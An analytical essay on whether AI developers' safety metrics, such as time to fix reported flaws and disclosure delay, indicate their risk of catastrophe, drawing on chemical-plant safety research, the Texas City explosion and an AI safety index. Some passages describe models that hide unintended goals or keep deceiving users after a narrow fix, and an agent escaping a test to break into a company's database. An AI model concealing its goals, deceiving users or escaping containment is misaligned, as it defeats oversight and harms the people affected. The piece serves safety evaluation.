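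*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether everyday safety predicts major accidents at US chemical facilities. For 1996 to 2000, it compared each site's rate of work injuries and illnesses with the accidents the site reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. The 1,086 sites ranged from oil refineries to poultry plants that use dangerous refrigerants.

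Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link in either direction between sites' injury rates and their chemical accidents, after adjusting for how hazardous their chemical processes were. Before the adjustment, the 53 sites that reported a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or major property damage had injury rates 24% lower than the others. Sites with high injury rates, such as poultry plants, tend to have less hazardous chemical processes. The data weakly suggested that sites with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers had more chemical accidents that hurt people. A very high injury rate may therefore be a warning sign, but a low rate is weak evidence that a site is safe from chemical accidents.

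The study had only 53 sites in the serious group, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. Some of those accidents were also far smaller than Texas City, since $100,000 of property damage was enough to count.

Many safety specialists believe that good habits carry over. They expect managers who train their staff well, listen to them and follow up on small problems to do the same with large ones, because both depend on the same culture. Liu and colleagues' results offer some support. The signs of poor upkeep they measured aren't necessarily weaknesses that an attacker would use, but they helped to predict incidents, perhaps because they reflect how carefully an organisation runs its network. However, this evidence covers two parts of computer security, which have much more in common with each other than with the control of a dangerous AI system.

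Both views can be partly right. Suppose a firm's record on small failures and its risk of a large one both depend partly on the firm's discipline and partly on separate causes. If discipline accounts for a quarter of the variation in each, their correlation is 0.25. Choosing the firm with the better record would then identify the safer of two firms about 58% of the time (assuming both quantities follow a bell curve), compared with 50% for a coin toss. If discipline accounts for half the variation, this rises to 67%. Discipline can therefore affect both kinds of failure even if a better record is only weak evidence that one firm is safer than another.

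#### Is there carry-over among AI developers?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index offers a rough check on whether good practice in one domain carries over to others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains, as one would expect if it did. But reviewers who graded several domains may have let a good impression of a firm in one affect their grades in another, and firms that publish more give reviewers more to credit in every domain.

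The pattern is also weaker where the evidence comes from tests. Meta came fourth in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, but got a D- for current harms, a domain that relies heavily on benchmarks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. Google DeepMind got the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but FAR.AI's random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for its model and none for theirs, so a firm may be better at testing for dangers than at blocking them.

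### What the metrics miss in AI

A faster response to failures reduces only part of the harm they do. If *N* failures each do harm *h* at once and further harm *r* each day until the firm responds *t* days later, the total harm is *N*(*h* + *rt*). A faster response lowers *t*, which reduces *Nrt* but not *Nh*.

Suppose each failure does some immediate harm plus 1 unit a day until the firm responds, and the firm cuts its response time from 60 days to 10. If the immediate harm is 10 units, the total harm per failure falls from 70 to 20, or by 71%. If the immediate harm is 1,000 units, the total falls from 1,060 to 1,010, or by less than 5%. Stolen passwords are closer to the first case, because the thief needs time to use them, while usable instructions for a biological weapon are closer to the second, because nobody can take them back.

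The formula also shows that a firm can respond quickly and still do a lot of harm if it has many failures. The Texas City refinery spent 33% more on maintenance in 2003–04, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so a scorecard that credited this spending would have rewarded the refinery for having more to repair.

The two metrics are much more informative about some AI dangers than others:

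| Danger | What time to fix shows | What disclosure delay shows |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a known jailbreak | How long the attack keeps working | Little, unless the misuse counts as an incident |
| An AI agent breaks into someone's computers | How soon the firm prevents a repeat | How soon victims can protect themselves |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Whether the firm leaves reported security holes open | How soon others learn of the theft, though nobody can recall the copy |
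| A model pursues goals its developer didn't intend | Little, because a model that hides its goals gives nobody a flaw to report | Only what the firm has noticed |
| A firm decides to train a model that it can't control | Nothing | Nothing |

Time to fix covers only the security holes that someone has reported. A firm might close every one of those within a day and still have no defence against an employee who steals a copy of its model weights. If nobody had reported that weakness, the firm's time to fix would still be excellent.

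A fast repair could be misleading if a model has misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer did not intend. If the developer trains a model to stop deceiving users in one situation, the model may still deceive them in others. The repair would still count as complete if testers tried only variants of the reported case.

Responding well to failures matters for severe dangers if early failures are small and resemble later ones. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a small company's database, that might be an early sign of a much worse escape by a more capable model. A developer that investigates quickly and tells its rivals could prevent the worse escape. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In such cases, the safety benefit comes mainly from what developers learn.

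Texas City shows how firms can fail to learn from such warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had investigated only three of eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same vent system. A metric for AI developers could therefore measure how many escapes and break-ins a firm traced to their cause, as well as how soon it announced them.

### Must a hard-to-excuse metric be narrow?

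A poor score is hard to excuse only when improvement is cheap, everyone agrees on the goal, and a competitor has already succeeded. Minor matters seem more likely to meet these conditions than major ones. Answering email from security researchers fits them well, but deciding whether to train a more dangerous model doesn't, because a firm that stopped could lose its business and people disagree about whether stopping would help.

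The firms' statements about pausing show how hard the broad questions are. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support. But their support was conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify. A firm that keeps training can therefore say that stopping alone would achieve little, which is a tradeoff excuse that no metric can refute.

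There is also an economic argument that these metrics will be narrow. If a safety measure were cheap, agreed on and important, sensible firms would already have taken it, so any measures not yet taken would be either unimportant or expensive.

This argument assumes that firms pay attention, which BP often didn't. All 15 people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the vent. Emptying the trailers before the restart would have cost very little. The refinery was also 13 years late with a study of whether its pressure relief system could cope with an emergency. The trailers seem important partly in hindsight, because industry guidelines had underestimated how badly an explosion would damage them. The overdue study is a better example, because federal rules required it and BP had no good reason for the delay.

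So a hard-to-excuse metric doesn't have to be narrow. The conditions limit how much an improvement can cost, but not how much harm it can prevent. Some possible metrics for AI developers come closer to the largest dangers than time to fix does:

- **Warning the authorities.** The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Sending a notice is cheap, and a scorecard could time it.
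- **Authority to stop a release.** The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Any firm can say publicly who has this power, if anyone does.
- **Time to halt.** In a drill, an outside observer could measure how long a firm takes to shut down every running copy of a model on its own servers after someone gives the order.

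Each of these metrics has an easy part that a firm has little excuse for skipping and a harder part that it can more easily justify leaving out. A firm can easily name the person who can stop a release, but giving that person a veto over the chief executive changes who runs the company, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Similarly, a firm can practise a shutdown at little cost, but shutting down a profitable model for a month is expensive. The metrics can usefully show that a firm is able to act, but not that it would.

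They also need a peer for comparison, which a government or customer could provide by asking several firms for their figures at once.

On questions that remain expensive and disputed, a scorecard can still report what each firm did and the reason it gave, though readers would have to judge the reasons themselves. Omitting these questions because the answers are debatable would simplify the scorecard but make it much less useful.

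### Could the metrics draw effort from more important work?

Measuring some tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones, as it did at Texas City. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that managers watched personal safety more closely because it "counted" for or against them. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and not enough about catastrophes.

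Regulators can have the same problem. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) quotes the board's finding that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, had focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes. A regulator that chose which AI developers to inspect based on time to fix could similarly miss a firm that fixes reported problems quickly but trains models recklessly.

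Even good measures can do harm if there are too many of them. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that headquarters had overloaded refinery staff with well-intentioned programmes, and that this "initiative overload" may have undermined process safety. This is a reason to keep a scorecard short, since ten metrics that each take little work can together take up a lot of a small team's time.

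The main reply is that a developer needs few people to keep time to fix and disclosure delay short. Suppose it receives 300 serious reports a year, and each takes one engineer ten working days. That is 3,000 days, or a year's work for about 14 engineers. Unlike a small firm, a company with thousands of employees can hire that many without moving anyone from alignment research, which needs different skills anyway.

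The reply also addresses only the cost of the work. Executives, journalists and regulators have limited attention, and hiring engineers doesn't give them more. The greater danger may be that a firm with a good score comes to believe it is safe, or persuades others that it is. BP's injury rate did the most damage by reassuring executives who might otherwise have intervened.

A scorecard's makers can reduce this danger by scoring each kind of risk separately. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend something similar in their audit of public evidence on ten AI models. They argue that capability, resistance to misuse and openness about governance should be reported separately, because a single safety score hides the differences between them. On a scorecard for firms, a good score for time to fix would then appear beside a blank for the security of model weights, and readers could see that nobody had measured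 that security.

### What evidence would settle the question?

To find out whether faster repair reduces harm, researchers would need to know whether anyone exploited each reported flaw before it was fixed. Developers could often check this by searching their logs for the attack. But simply comparing fast and slow repairs would be misleading, because firms hurry most when someone is already exploiting the flaw. Fast repairs might then appear to cause attacks.

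A change in the disclosure deadline would give a fairer comparison, because it changes the pressure on firms for reasons unrelated to any particular flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give other software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes critical and high-severity flaws in their products. Researchers could compare similar flaws reported shortly before and after the change to see whether the makers repaired them sooner and whether fewer attacks followed. The result would apply to ordinary software, so researchers would have to repeat the study for jailbreaks.

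Testing whether a firm's record on repair times carries over to other aspects of safety requires a different study. Independent testers would measure those aspects at each firm, such as how well it protects its weights or how much of its agents' activity it monitors. They should not know the firm's repair times, so that a good record couldn't influence them. The researchers should also state in advance which results they expect to be related, because with enough indicators, some would match by chance.

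The hardest problem is that there are too few firms to study. Even if the true correlation between repair speed and another safety measure were an impressive 0.5, a study of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would detect it only about a quarter of the time at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 29 firms. If the correlation were 0.25, the study would need more than 120 firms, and there aren't that many frontier developers in the world.

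Researchers could get more data by following each firm over several years or by measuring its products separately. But the same managers and systems affect all of a company's results, so twenty quarterly figures from one company aren't twenty independent cases. Researchers could also include companies that build products on other developers' models. They could start with Piao and colleagues' survey of 264 AI companies' disclosure policies and match it with later breaches, as Liu and colleagues did with their measurements. But a link found among small software companies might not hold for a firm that trains the most capable models.

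Disasters will hopefully be too rare to provide much data. Suppose that nine developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. If each had the same independent risk every year, that record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about 6% per firm per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the nine firms in the sixth year would be about 45%.
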